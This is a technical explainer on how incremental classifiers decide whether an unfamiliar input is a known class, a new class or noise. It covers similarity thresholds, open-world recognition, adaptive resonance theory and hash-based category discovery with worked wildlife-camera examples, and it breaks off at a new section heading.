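# Opening a new class for novel inputs in incremental classifiers: how thresholds separate novelty from noise

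## What has to be decided: known class, new class or noise

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a set of classes, such as a photograph to a species or a recording to a word. Most classifiers learn a fixed set of classes once, from labelled examples. An incremental classifier can add classes after it has gone into use. If no human tells it that a new class has appeared, it needs a rule for handling inputs that look unfamiliar. Such an input may be an unusual example of a known class or the first example of a new one. It may also be noise, which is either corruption that carries no information about any class or an input that belongs to no class.

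Modern systems usually compare feature vectors rather than raw images. A feature vector is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input, and training pushes the network to give similar vectors to inputs of the same class. Each class can then be represented by a prototype, a single stored vector that is usually the mean of the class's examples. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) assigns an input x to the class c with the smallest distance d(x, c) = ‖f(x) − m(c)‖, where f(x) is the feature vector of x and m(c) is the prototype of c. Adding a class requires one new vector, and the other prototypes need no change as long as the feature network stays the same.

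Rebuffi and colleagues also set out what class-incremental learning requires. The program must learn from a stream in which examples of different classes appear at different times, and it must be able to classify competently among all the classes seen so far at any moment. Its memory and computation must stay bounded or grow very slowly, so it can't store every example and retrain from scratch. Neural networks trained only on the new classes lose much of their accuracy on the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) surveys the remedies. In *iCaRL*, however, each new class arrives with labelled examples, so a person has already judged that the class is new. When the examples have no labels, the program must make that judgement itself.

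### Three unfamiliar frames from one camera

Ecologists leave cameras in the field to photograph passing animals, and use classifiers to help sort the images. SpeciesNet, the largest wildlife classifier described in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues, 2025), covers about 2,000 species. It works under the closed-world assumption that every input belongs to a class from training, so it mislabels any other animal as one of those species. Such models need retraining before they can recognise a new species, as *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) points out, and those trained at one set of locations do poorly at others.

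A classifier for a camera in southern Africa might know the ten classes in Huo and colleagues' African dataset, including lion, hyena, buffalo and wildebeest, but have been trained only on daylight photographs. One night the camera records three odd frames. The first shows an aardvark, which is not one of the ten classes, so the classifier should open a new class. The second is a grey smear from a fogged lens, which it should discard. The third shows a hyena in infrared, which it should label "hyena". The infrared hyena is a case of covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the set of classes stays the same.

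All three frames may lie far from every prototype, and we can't tell why from the distance alone. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, list several reasons why an input may differ from the training data: the training set never covers every situation, sensors break, conditions drift, and people sometimes construct inputs to mislead the classifier. They call declining to classify such inputs novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection is declining to classify inputs in a region where the model cannot recover the right answer, for instance because two classes overlap there. A silhouette at dusk that could be a lion or a hyena is ambiguous but not new.

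A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input belongs to a known class. In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult examine a common formula that turns distances into probabilities by making the probability of each class proportional to exp(−d/2) and scaling the results to sum to one. With two classes, an image at distance 2 from the lion prototype and 12 from the hyena prototype is classified as a lion with probability 99.3 per cent. An image at distances 100 and 110 gets the same result, because only the difference between the distances matters. The scaling assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes, so an image of an aardvark can be classified as a lion with near certainty.

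### Two errors and one threshold

A simple remedy is a similarity threshold, which lets an input join the nearest class only if its similarity to that class reaches a set minimum. In adaptive resonance theory, a family of neural networks that open classes by such a test, this threshold is called vigilance. Two errors are possible. A false opening creates a class for an input that belongs to a known class or is noise. A false merge puts an input from a novel class, a real class that the system does not yet hold, into a known one.

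Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, because the similarities of known and novel inputs overlap. Suppose the infrared hyena has a similarity of 0.55 to the hyena prototype, while a hartebeest, an antelope missing from the list, has a similarity of 0.70 to the wildebeest prototype. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier correctly accepts the hyena but mistakes the hartebeest for a wildebeest. With a threshold of 0.8, it correctly rejects the hartebeest as a wildebeest but opens a false class for the hyena. At 0.6 it gets both wrong, and no threshold gets both right.

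Huo and colleagues measured this overlap by setting each method's threshold to accept 95 per cent of the images of listed animals, then finding the share of images of unlisted animals that also passed. When the score was the probability of the top class, 19 per cent passed on the African list and 29 per cent on a Swedish one. Their own method, which checks whether the distances to the prototypes agree with the classifier's probabilities, let through 15 and 17 per cent respectively. A rival method based on nearest neighbours let through only 9 per cent on the Swedish list but 29 per cent on the African. The tests were demanding because the researchers chose unlisted species that resemble the listed ones.

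The trade-off is worse when novel inputs are rare. If the camera takes 1,000 frames of listed animals and 20 of aardvarks, a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of the listed-animal frames rejects 50 of them. If it also accepts 15 per cent of the aardvark frames, 3 are assigned to known classes and 17 are rejected. About three-quarters of the 67 rejected frames therefore show listed animals. If the system only rejects frames, an ecologist has to review all 67. A system that opens classes may create dozens of spurious ones, which match no real class or duplicate an existing one, and each then competes for later frames.

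The trade-off remains in theory, although one side of it can be defined precisely. Bendale and Boult define open space as the region far from every training example, and open space risk as the share of a class's total acceptance that falls in that region. They prove that if scores decrease with distance from known examples, some threshold always reduces this risk to zero. They add that a classifier using that threshold may generalise little or not at all, accepting hardly anything beyond its training examples.

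How much each error matters depends on the use. In *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020) use a score that penalises known inputs called unknown and unknown inputs called known equally. An ecologist looking for a rare species would hardly do the same, since having a few extra frames to check matters much less than missing an animal. Both errors can also persist in a system that builds its own classes. When two new classes fall into one cluster, Jafarzadeh and colleagues' method cannot separate them afterwards, and when it makes too many clusters, each new class is too narrow to cover the real one.

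### Four tasks with different outputs

Several research fields use some version of this test, and their results are easy to confuse because the fields ask for different outputs.

| Task | Output for each input | What follows an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection | Familiar or unfamiliar | Nothing further |
| Open-set recognition | A known class, or "unknown" | Nothing further |
| Open-world recognition | A known class, or "unknown" | Labelling, then a new class |
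| On-the-fly category discovery | A known class or a new one | A new class at once, without a label |

An outlier detector decides only whether an input is unfamiliar, while open-set recognition must also name the known classes, such as lion or hyena. The two are also usually tested differently. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) observe in *Open-world Machine Learning* that work on out-of-distribution detection, a close relative of outlier detection, usually takes its unfamiliar inputs from an unrelated dataset, whereas open-set tests hold back some classes of the same dataset. Telling an aardvark from a car is much easier than telling a hartebeest from a wildebeest, so a good result with unrelated inputs is weak evidence that a method will recognise held-back classes as unfamiliar. He, Liu and Han (2025) note in *Category Discovery* that neither task includes grouping the flagged inputs, so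 the program doesn't have to notice when two rejected frames show the same kind of animal.

Open-world recognition, which Bendale and Boult defined in 2015, adds the learning of new classes in a cycle with three components. A recognition function uses a novelty detector to decide whether to return a known label or 0, for unknown. The simplest detector is a minimum threshold on the best class score. A labelling process then examines the inputs marked 0 and adds any new classes it finds to the list of known classes. An incremental learning function adds a scoring function for each new class, and each scoring function must keep its open space risk under control. Bendale and Boult would like to automate the whole cycle, but they assume that humans supply the labels.

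According to Jafarzadeh and colleagues, early evaluations of open-world systems supplied labels for all unfamiliar inputs, including those the detector had mistaken for known classes. These mistakes did no lasting harm because the correct labels arrived anyway, so the scores were unrealistically good.

On-the-fly category discovery works without a human in the process. Du, Chang and colleagues introduced the task in *On-the-fly Category Discovery* (2023) because they found it unsatisfying only to reject unfamiliar inputs. A person who has never seen a hedgehog can still recognise that several pictures show the same unfamiliar creature. Earlier category discovery methods could use the unlabelled images during training and sort them in one batch. In the new task, training uses only labelled examples of known classes (the support set), and each later input gets its answer on arrival. *PACO*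 (2026) specifies that the method has no access to future data and no second pass.

The formal version of this task leaves out the camera's fogged frame. In *DP-BOA* (2026), each arriving input either joins an existing category or causes the "birth of a new one". Every input in the test stream belongs to a known or a novel class, so a fogged frame has no correct answer. A method can therefore score well on the standard benchmark without being able to recognise noise, which a camera in the field would need to do from the first night.

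### From an unfamiliar input to a new class

*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes novel instances from novel classes. An input gets a novelty score against each known class, and it is a novel instance if the lowest of these scores reaches a threshold. A novel class is a new label that the system creates and assigns to some novel instances. Not every novel instance needs a new class. For example, an anomaly that never recurs may be novel and still not need one.

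Most work on category discovery uses "novel class" to mean a real class in the world. In that usage, the label that a system creates for fogged frames is a spurious class because no real class corresponds to it, although Liu and colleagues' definition counts it as a novel class.

Hendrickx and colleagues point out that the distinction between an outlier and a member of a new class is unimportant for a system that only rejects. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer for both the aardvark and the fogged lens, and the same person can deal with both. A system that has to detect and learn new classes must tell the two apart. Some systems don't make this distinction. Jafarzadeh and colleagues describe unsupervised incremental learners that immediately turn an unfamiliar input into a class, even when it is a single example or noise. Good rejection scores are therefore weak evidence that a method will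 create good classes.

### The grain of the classes

Whether an input is new also depends on how broad the classes are. A dog of an unfamiliar breed belongs to a new class in a breed classifier but to a known class in a species classifier. Liu and colleagues describe a system whose "animal" class so far contains dogs and chickens. A tiger is a novel instance for this system, but it can go in the existing class.

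In the wildlife tests of Huo and colleagues, too, whether an animal counts as unknown depends on the model's list of classes. The researchers treated hares as an unknown class when they tested the African model, but left the same pictures out of the evaluation of the Swedish model, which has a class "Rabbit/Hare".

Rastegar, Doughty and Snoek (2023) argue in *Learn to Categorize or Categorize to Learn?* that an input has a sequence of descriptions at different levels of abstraction rather than a single correct category. For example, one photograph may show an animal that is a mammal, a bat and a flying fox. Open-set recognition can avoid choosing a level by rejecting whatever is new, but category discovery has to choose one when it opens a class.

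Grain is only part of the choice, since the same objects can also be grouped by unrelated properties. *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (2023) introduces Clevr-4, a set of synthetic images with four independent taxonomies based on shape, colour, texture and the number of objects. A red cube can be new in one taxonomy and familiar in another. The image alone doesn't show which taxonomy is meant, so the classifier has to infer it from the labelled classes. This works only if the new classes are similar in kind to the labelled ones, so labelled animals give little help in sorting cars. According to *Meta Discovery* (2021), novel classes can be discovered when they share high-level features with known classes, as different plants share leaves, stems and roots.

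A system can find a real regularity and still open the wrong class. One of Jafarzadeh and colleagues' learners made one class for tree trunks and another for tree tops. Both groups make visual sense, but people had labeled the trees by genus and species, so the two classes lowered the score. Whether the classes are spurious depends on how the user wanted the trees grouped.

In practice, class lists often mix broad and narrow classes, which makes a single threshold harder to defend. The African list has a class for the lion and another for Felidae, the cat family. A caracal, a wild cat, belongs in the family class but would need its own class on a list of species. If both classes share one similarity threshold, a value strict enough to keep other cats out of "lion" may be too strict for a class that covers a whole family.

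## Opening a class when no match passes a fixed threshold

Adaptive resonance theory, or ART, provides an early and detailed procedure for opening classes by a similarity threshold. Stephen Grossberg introduced it in 1976 as a theory of how people process information, and he and Gail Carpenter later built a series of neural networks on it. ART 1 (1987) sorts binary patterns, while Fuzzy ART (1991) accepts features with any value between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch, 2019) describes Fuzzy ART as arguably the most widely used ART model. Fuzzy ART needs no labels. It takes inputs one at a time and forms classes as it goes, and the user controls how many it forms mainly by setting the threshold, called vigilance.

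### Choosing a candidate and testing it

An ART network stores a vector of weights for each class. When an input arrives, the network scores every class and chooses the one with the highest score. It then compares the match between the input and that class with the vigilance ρ, a number between 0 and 1. If the match reaches ρ, the network enters a state called resonance and adjusts the class's weights to incorporate the input. If the match falls short, the network resets the class, which excludes it for as long as the input lasts, and tests the class with the next highest score. If no class passes, the network opens a new class for the input.

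A classifier with a simple threshold on the nearest prototype tests only one class. ART needs a search because its score and its match measure different things, so the class with the highest score may fail the match threshold while another passes. No weights change during the search, so a failed trial leaves the stored classes intact. *Deep ARTMAP* (Melton, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2025) still uses this cycle, in a network that stacks several ART modules.

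### The formulas of Fuzzy ART

*Fuzzy ART* (Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen, 1991) takes an input a with M features, each between 0 and 1, and appends the complement of each feature to give I = (a, 1 − a), which has 2M entries. This step, called complement coding, makes the entries of every coded input add up to M, because each feature and its complement add up to 1.

Let |x| stand for the sum of the entries of x, and let x ∧ y stand for the vector that takes the smaller of the two values in each position. The score of class j, with weights w_j, is the choice function:

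T_j = |I ∧ w_j| / (α + |w_j|)

The choice parameter α is a small positive number. The class with the largest T_j then has to pass the match test:

|I ∧ w_j| / |I| ≥ ρ

The numerators are identical. The choice function divides by the size of the weights, so it measures how fully the input contains the pattern stored for the class. The match function divides by the size of the input and measures how fully the stored pattern contains the input. A class that passes learns by the rule

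w_j(new) = β(I ∧ w_j(old)) + (1 − β)w_j(old)

where the learning rate β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 1, which Carpenter and colleagues call fast learning, the weights drop to the new minimum at once.

An unused class has every weight set to 1, so the first input it receives becomes its weight vector. Unused classes also compete for each input, and they score about one half because |I| is M and their 2M weights add up to 2M. When α is negligible and the vigilance is above 0.5, any used class that passes the vigilance test scores higher than an unused one, so the network never opens a new class while a suitable one exists.

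Complement coding gives the weights a geometric meaning. With two features, each class is a rectangle with weight vector (u, 1 − v), where u is the lower left corner and v the upper right. A class with a single example is a point. Under fast learning, each accepted input expands the rectangle only as much as needed to enclose that input. With M features, the rectangle becomes an M-dimensional box. Boxes can grow but never shrink, because the weights can never increase.

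### Four inputs at a vigilance of 0.8

Suppose a wildlife camera measures two features of each animal, body size and coat brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let ρ be 0.8 and β be 1, with α close to zero. The first animal, at (0.2, 0.2), opens class 1 with the weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8). The second, at (0.4, 0.3), has the coded form (0.4, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7). The smaller values at each position are 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, which add up to 1.7, and dividing by M = 2 gives a match of 0.85. This is above ρ, so the animal joins class 1, whose rectangle now runs from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.3).

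| Input | Classes tried | Match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | None yet | – | Opens class 1 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | Class 1 | 0.85 | Joins class 1 |
| (0.5, 0.4) | Class 1 | 0.75 | Opens class 2 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | Class 1, then class 2 | 0.55, then 0.60 | Opens class 3 |

The third animal belongs to a species the camera has not recorded before. Its match of 0.75 falls below the vigilance, so the network correctly opens class 2. The fourth input is another animal of the first species, but glare from the flash has raised its brightness reading from 0.2 to 0.9. The network tries class 1 first because it has the higher score (0.65 against 0.60), even though class 2 has the better match. Neither match reaches the vigilance, so the network opens class 3.

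Class 2 corresponds to a real species and class 3 to a reading corrupted by glare, but the network opens both in the same way. Changing the vigilance ρ does not help, because the corrupted reading scores as more novel than the new species. The network opens a class for the species only if ρ is above 0.75, but it opens one for the glare at any value above 0.5. Lowering ρ to 0.7 would therefore merge the new species into class 1 and still leave the spurious class in place.

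Class 3 also affects later inputs. An animal at (0.3, 0.7) would match it at 0.85 and join it, although neither of the other two classes would accept that animal. A spurious class can thus gain genuine members, and the basic algorithm has no step for removing it.

### The limit on the size of a class

Vigilance puts an exact limit on how far a box can grow. Carpenter and colleagues define the size |R| of a box as the sum of its side lengths. From the form of the weight vector, |w| = M − |R|. If R′ is the smallest box that encloses both the existing box and a new input, then |I ∧ w| = M − |R′|, and the match equals 1 − |R′|/M. The input passes only if this is at least ρ, which means that

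|R′| ≤ M(1 − ρ)

In the example, the limit is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Adding the third animal would have stretched class 1 to a width of 0.3 and a height of 0.2, a total of 0.5, so it could not join the class.

Carpenter and colleagues proved that, with complement coding and fast learning, boxes grow to at most this size and then stay fixed, whatever the sequence of inputs. When α approaches zero, each input in a finite set needs only one presentation, and repeating the set changes no weights. Some inputs may still fall in a different class the second time, because other boxes have since grown over them.

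Since the limit applies to the sum of the sides, a box can be long in one feature if it is short in the others. This matters when there are many features. With 100 features and a vigilance of 0.8, the sides may add up to 20, and a change in a single feature, however large, lowers the match by at most 0.01. A novel class that differs from a known one only in a single feature would almost certainly merge with it.

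The vigilance limit also determines how broad the classes are. Raising it makes them narrower, until at the extreme each class stores a single example. Melton and colleagues describe a design called self-consistent modular ART, which avoids settling on one level of breadth by running a chain of modules with rising vigilance. Each class in one module splits into one or more classes in the next, but a person still has to set the vigilance for every level. Brito da Silva and colleagues point out in their survey that ART users don't have to choose the number of clusters but must choose a vigilance instead, which is also hard.

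### Eight classes from random points

Carpenter and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a simulation. They presented random points from the unit square to Fuzzy ART with fast learning, α near zero and ρ = 0.4, which allows rectangles of size up to 1.2. Fuzzy ART opened a class for the first point and expanded its rectangle to include the next two. Including the fourth would have made the rectangle too large, so Fuzzy ART opened a second class. Eventually eight rectangles covered the whole square, and learning stopped.

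This result supports the paper's claim that classes do not multiply without end. But points drawn at random from the whole square contain no groups, so the eight classes reflect the vigilance and the order of the points rather than structure in the data. A point inside an existing box always passes the vigilance test, because accepting it doesn't stretch the box. Once boxes cover the whole space, the network can therefore never open another class, and it assigns inputs from any novel class to the existing ones.

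By contrast, the network kept opening new classes when it received the same sequence of points without complement coding. The weights of a class then record only the smallest value seen for each feature, so they shrink towards zero. For example, if ρ is 0.4 and the first input is (0.9, 0.1), a second input of (0.1, 0.2) matches at 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, and reduces the weights to (0.1, 0.1). When the first input returns, its match with its original class is only 0.2/1.0 = 0.2, so it fails the test and opens a second class. In the simulation, classes with shrunken weights accumulated near the origin, where the network rarely used them. These spurious classes come from the way the inputs are coded, but a user who saw only the growing count might wrongly blame noise or a low threshold.

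### Noise around a real class

Complement coding stops this erosion but leaves Fuzzy ART sensitive to ordinary noise. A box has to enclose every input it accepts, so its size depends on the extremes and not on the typical member. By the theorem, all the examples of a real class fit in one box only if their range, averaged over the features, is at most 1 − ρ. At a vigilance of 0.8, a species whose readings vary over a range of 0.2 in each feature just fits. If noise widens the range to 0.3, the species must be split across several boxes. The range of a sample tends to widen as more examples arrive, so a long stream makes a split more likely even when the noise stays the same.

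In *Comparative Analysis of Fuzzy ART and ART-2A Network Clustering Performance* (1998), Frank, Kraiss and Kuhlen compared Fuzzy ART with several versions of ART 2-A, a network from the same family, on two-dimensional and high-dimensional inputs. Fuzzy ART was less suitable for noisy inputs, while the ART 2-A networks remained stable.

The learning rules suggest why. In ART 2-A, the new weights are βx + (1 − β)w, a weighted average of the input x and the old weights w. A bad reading moves the prototype part of the way towards itself, and later inputs can move the prototype back. In Fuzzy ART, a bad reading that passes the vigilance test stretches the box, which cannot shrink again. The option that Carpenter and colleagues call fast-commit slow-recode lowers the learning rate after the first example, which only reduces the stretch from any one input.

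Averaging can make prototypes and class boundaries cycle endlessly. Carpenter and colleagues cite Moore, who showed this in 1989 for a clustering algorithm that accepts an input within a fixed distance of a prototype and then moves the prototype towards it. Fuzzy ART's one-way learning rule prevents such cycles, but it also makes the effects of noise permanent.

Williamson introduced Gaussian ART in 1996 to reduce the number of extra classes created by noise. It replaces the box with a bell-shaped distribution. Each class stores a mean μ, a standard deviation σ for each feature and a count n of its members. The match is exp(−½ Σ (x_i − μ_i)²/σ_i²), which falls with distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. A new member shifts the mean by only 1/n of the distance to it, so a class with many members barely moves. A class with one example has no spread, so the user must supply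 an initial standard deviation. According to the survey by Brito da Silva and colleagues, this value directly affects how many classes form. Gaussian ART handles scatter near a class better than the glare in the camera example, because a reading far from every class still fails every match test and opens a new class.

### Raising vigilance after a wrong prediction

A classifier can use labels to adjust the threshold case by case. *ARTMAP* (Carpenter, Grossberg and Reynolds, 1991) joins two ART modules, one for inputs and one for labels, through a map that records which label each input class predicts. Several input classes may predict the same label. For each new example, the input module's vigilance threshold starts from a baseline, which can be as low as zero.

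When the chosen class predicts the wrong label, ARTMAP raises the vigilance until it just exceeds the match of that class. The class then fails the test, and the search continues until ARTMAP finds a class that passes and predicts the right label, or opens a new one. Vigilance returns to the baseline before the next example. Carpenter and colleagues call this match tracking. If the baseline in the camera example were 0.5, the animal at (0.5, 0.4) would at first join class 1 with its match of 0.75. If its label named a different species, ARTMAP would raise the vigilance just above 0.75 and open a new class. The next animal would again be tested against 0.5.

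Raising the vigilance can rule out other classes besides the one that made the mistake. Carpenter and colleagues show this with three binary inputs, 111000, 111100 and 111110, where the first and third have the same label and the second has another. The first two inputs create classes 1 and 2. The network then assigns the third input to class 2, with a match of 4/5, and predicts the wrong label. If the network excluded only class 2, it would assign the third input to class 1, which has the right label and a match of 3/5. Training would appear to succeed, but the next time the input appeared without a label, the network would assign it to class 2 again. Match tracking instead raises the vigilance above 4/5, which also rules out class 1, so the network opens a new class for the third input.

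The method fails when an input matches a stored class perfectly but has a different label. Vigilance would have to rise above 1, a threshold no class can meet, so the network learns no new prediction from that input.

Carpenter and colleagues tested ARTMAP on 8,124 mushroom descriptions, each with 22 observable features, such as odour and cap colour, and labelled edible or poisonous. They compared a baseline vigilance of 0, which always forces an answer, with a baseline of 0.7, at which the network outputs "I don't know" if no class matches well enough. The table gives averages over ten runs for two training set sizes, with the range in the number of input classes.

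| Training examples | Baseline vigilance | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Input classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 87.6% | 12.4% | – | 4–6 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 62.3% | 0.9% | 36.8% | 14–18 |
| 500 | 0 | 98.4% | 1.6% | – | 9–22 |
| 500 | 0.7 | 97.7% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 48–64 |

The higher baseline nearly eliminated wrong answers, which is desirable when identifying edible mushrooms. After 30 examples, though, the network left more than a third of the test set unclassified and used about three times as many classes. Every test mushroom was either edible or poisonous, and the network had already learned both labels. The experiment therefore measures the drawbacks of caution on known classes, not how well ARTMAP would recognise something that belonged to neither.

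Match tracking raises the vigilance only when a label contradicts the network's prediction. In an unlabelled stream, the vigilance therefore stays at its baseline and the network behaves like plain ART. An incorrect label that contradicts the prediction forces a finer class just as a correct one does. Deliberate manipulation is also a research topic for *Fuzzy ARTMAP*, the version for features between 0 and 1. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) is one example.

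### The order of the inputs

The classes ART forms depend on the order of the inputs. If the first three animals in the camera example came in reverse, the one at (0.5, 0.4) would open the first class and the one at (0.4, 0.3) would join it with a match of 0.9. The animal at (0.2, 0.2) would then match at only 0.75 and open a second class. The original order also gives two classes, but it puts the animal at (0.4, 0.3) with the one at (0.2, 0.2).

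Order can change the number of classes too. For example, four animals might have the same brightness and body sizes of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, again with a vigilance of 0.8. If they arrive in ascending order, the first two form one class and the last two form another. If 0.4 and 0.6 arrive first, they form a class that cannot expand to include 0.1 or 0.9, so each of those opens its own class, making three in total. Whether an input counts as novel therefore depends partly on the order in which inputs happen to arrive, and a system that must classify each input on arrival cannot wait for later ones to find a better order.

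Dual-vigilance Fuzzy ART, a later variant, uses two thresholds to separate the size of a box from the extent of a class. The higher threshold decides, as before, whether an input can join an existing box. If the input fails, the network applies the lower threshold to the same box. An input that passes this second test gets a new box in the same class as the old one. Only an input that fails both thresholds can open a new class. With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.7, the four animals form a single class in both of the orders above, with two boxes in one case and three in the other.

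With the same thresholds, the animal at (0.5, 0.4) would get a new box inside class 1, while the glare at (0.2, 0.9) would open a new class. The animal belongs to a new species, so the lower threshold has turned a correct opening into a false merge. If it were a large member of the first species, the new box would be an improvement. Classes made of several boxes can also follow curved or elongated shapes, but the theorem no longer limits their extent, and a series of stray inputs between two species could gradually join them into one class.

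*Distributed dual vigilance fuzzy adaptive resonance theory learns online, retrieves arbitrarily-shaped clusters* (Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch, 2019) develops the idea further by making each class a small Fuzzy ART network. A global network compares the input with all the boxes of a class together, for instance by taking the best match or the average. A second stage, Merge ART, reduces the effect of input order by taking whole classes as inputs and joining those that match each other well enough. This can repair a real class that the input order has split, but Merge ART has no step for separating two real classes that share a box.

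The researchers tested the method on 30 datasets, with 30 runs each. When the inputs came in random order, the version with Merge ART did significantly better than the other ART networks. When the data were first sorted so that similar inputs came together, the difference between the best methods was no longer significant. This is consistent with input order having caused much of the trouble, though sorting requires the whole dataset in advance. The scores also overstate how well all the methods would do in the field, because the researchers chose the settings using the true classes, which a camera there would not have. They scanned the vigilance from 0 to 1 in small steps and kept the combination of settings whose results agreed best, on average, with those classes.

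Masuyama, Nojima and colleagues (2026) try to avoid that search in *PHIDA*. Their network still finds the nearest stored node, tests it against the vigilance and creates a new node if none passes. But it recalculates the vigilance during the stream, prunes isolated nodes and groups nodes into clusters in a separate step. They used one configuration for all 24 benchmark datasets. On streams whose distribution changed over time, PHIDA clustered the data better overall than the other online methods in the comparison that create nodes as they go.

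## Measuring similarity in learned features, and why one class splits into many

In the camera example, Fuzzy ART compared body size and coat brightness, two measurements a person had chosen. With learned feature vectors, the network's training determines which differences between images count. Training rewards the network for separating the known classes, but not for recording differences that don't help separate them.

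Suppose a network has learned to tell wildebeest from lions, hyenas and buffalo by body outline alone. A hartebeest has an outline similar to a wildebeest's but a longer face. Face shape wasn't needed to tell the original species apart, so the network may give a hartebeest almost the same feature vector as a wildebeest. If f(a) = f(b) for two images a and b, every similarity computed from f is the same for both, so no threshold can separate them. The features may also vary with pose or lighting, which moves images of one species apart.

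*Active Generalized Category Discovery* (2024) cites this incomplete transfer from old classes to new ones as a reason to have people label some of the novel images. *Assignment-Driven Hash Learning in a Hyper-Semantic Space* describes a related problem, in which the known classes dominate the feature space and make new classes harder to discover.

Many methods reduce the problem by starting from a network already trained on a large image collection and adjusting only its last block on the known classes. Two common starting points are DINO, trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, and CLIP, trained on images paired with text. In *TALON*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the same method with each. On Stanford Cars, which covers 196 car models, the method sorted 22.0 per cent of the novel-class images correctly with DINO and 43.6 per cent with CLIP. On ImageNet-100, which covers 100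 general categories, DINO did better, with 63.4 per cent against 54.9. But ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet, so DINO had already seen the "novel" classes, without labels, before the labelled stage of training.

### One pass and one answer per image

These results come from the standard protocol for on-the-fly category discovery. Researchers divide the classes of a labelled dataset into known and novel ones, usually half and half. Half the images of each known class form the support set, and the other half go into the test stream with all the images of the novel classes. The method sorts the stream in a single pass, and researchers use the stream's true labels only for scoring.

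The two datasets that researchers use most often to count classes are Stanford Cars and CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. According to *PACO*, the CUB support set has 1,498 images of 100 species, and the stream has 4,496 images of all 200. The Stanford Cars support set has 2,000 images of 98 models, and the stream has 6,144 images of all 196.

About two-thirds of the images in each stream belong to novel classes, because half of the known-class images go to the support set. A wildlife camera would record new species much less often, so wrongly opening new classes would do more harm there than in these benchmarks.

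### Strict and greedy accuracy

The classes that a method opens have no names, so researchers have to match them to real classes. They rank the method's classes by size and keep as many as there are real classes, which is 200 for CUB. Every image in the discarded classes counts as an error. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs each kept class with a different real class so that as many images as possible are correct.

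Strict Hungarian accuracy uses a single pairing for the whole stream. Greedy Hungarian accuracy uses one pairing for images of known classes and another for images of novel classes, so one of the method's classes can match both a known class and a novel one. Suppose a method wrongly merges 100 hyenas, a known class, and 100 aardvarks, a novel one, into a single class. Its strict accuracy is 50 per cent, but its greedy accuracy is 100 per cent because the merged class counts as "hyena" in the first pairing and "aardvark" in the second.

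In *Learning through Creation*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested their method on CIFAR-10, with five known and five novel classes. Accuracy on the known classes was 98.1 per cent by the greedy score and 19.3 per cent by the strict one. They attribute such drops to the small number of classes, which biases the pairing towards dominant novel classes. The make-up of the stream fits this explanation, because each novel class has twice as many images as each known class. When a known and a novel class share a cluster, the strict pairing therefore tends to assign it to the novel one.

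Even the strict score does not penalize a method for opening a new class for all the hyenas instead of labelling them "hyena", because the algorithm would pair that class with the real hyena class and count every image as correct. The score also does not depend on how many small classes a method opens. Ten stray images lower the score by the same amount whether they form one discarded class or ten, so the number of classes has to be reported alongside accuracy. The accuracies below are strict unless the text says otherwise.

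### Binary codes and flipped bits

SMILE, which Du and colleagues proposed when they introduced the task, replaces the feature vector with a short binary code, called a hash code. An extra network layer reduces the features to L numbers. Each positive number becomes a 1 and each negative number a 0. The code identifies the class, and a code that matches no existing class opens a new one.

Accounts differ on how closely the codes must match. Zhang and colleagues describe SMILE as assigning classes by the pattern of signs itself, while *DP-BOA* describes a rule based on a Hamming radius. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of bits in which they differ. A rule with radius r accepts codes that differ in at most r bits, so r = 0 requires an exact match.

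With exact matching, a tiny change in an image can open a duplicate class. Suppose L is 4 and two photographs of a hyena give the numbers (0.8, −0.6, 0.02, 0.5) and (0.8, −0.6, −0.01, 0.5). Their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, is above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. But the third number changes sign, so the codes are 1011 and 1001, and the second photograph opens a new class. Exact matching can also put dissimilar inputs in the same class. The vector (0.05, −0.6, 0.9, 0.01) also has the code 1011, although its cosine similarity to the first photograph is only 0.35.

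Longer codes give more chances for a bit to flip. If each bit independently has a 2 per cent chance of differing from the usual code of the class, the chance that an image matches all L bits is 0.98 to the power L, which is 72 per cent for 16 bits, 52 per cent for 32 and 27 per cent for 64. Wu and colleagues report the same tendency for SMILE, which opened 896 classes on Stanford Cars with 16 bits, 2,953 with 32 and 4,788 with 64. With 64 bits, it opened more than three classes for every four images in the stream.

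A Hamming radius tolerates some of these flips. In the same calculation, a radius of 1 raises the share of matching images at 32 bits from 52 to 87 per cent. But the radius is another form of similarity threshold and has the same trade-off. If the codes of two classes differ in 2r bits or fewer, where r is the radius, some inputs lie within the radius of both.

Prototypical hash encoding (PHE) keeps the binary codes but trains them around class prototypes. It stores several hash prototypes for each class, so that a class can cover more than one typical appearance, and tests new inputs with a Hamming radius. With 16 bits it opened 318 classes on CUB and 709 on Stanford Cars, and with 64 bits it opened 493 and 917. Code length matters much less than in SMILE, but the method still opens far too many classes. The improvement is uneven, possibly because a novel class has no labelled images from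 which to learn good prototypes. On Stanford Cars, the 16-bit version sorted 65.4 per cent of known-class images correctly but only 15.6 per cent of novel ones.

### Cosine similarity on the full features

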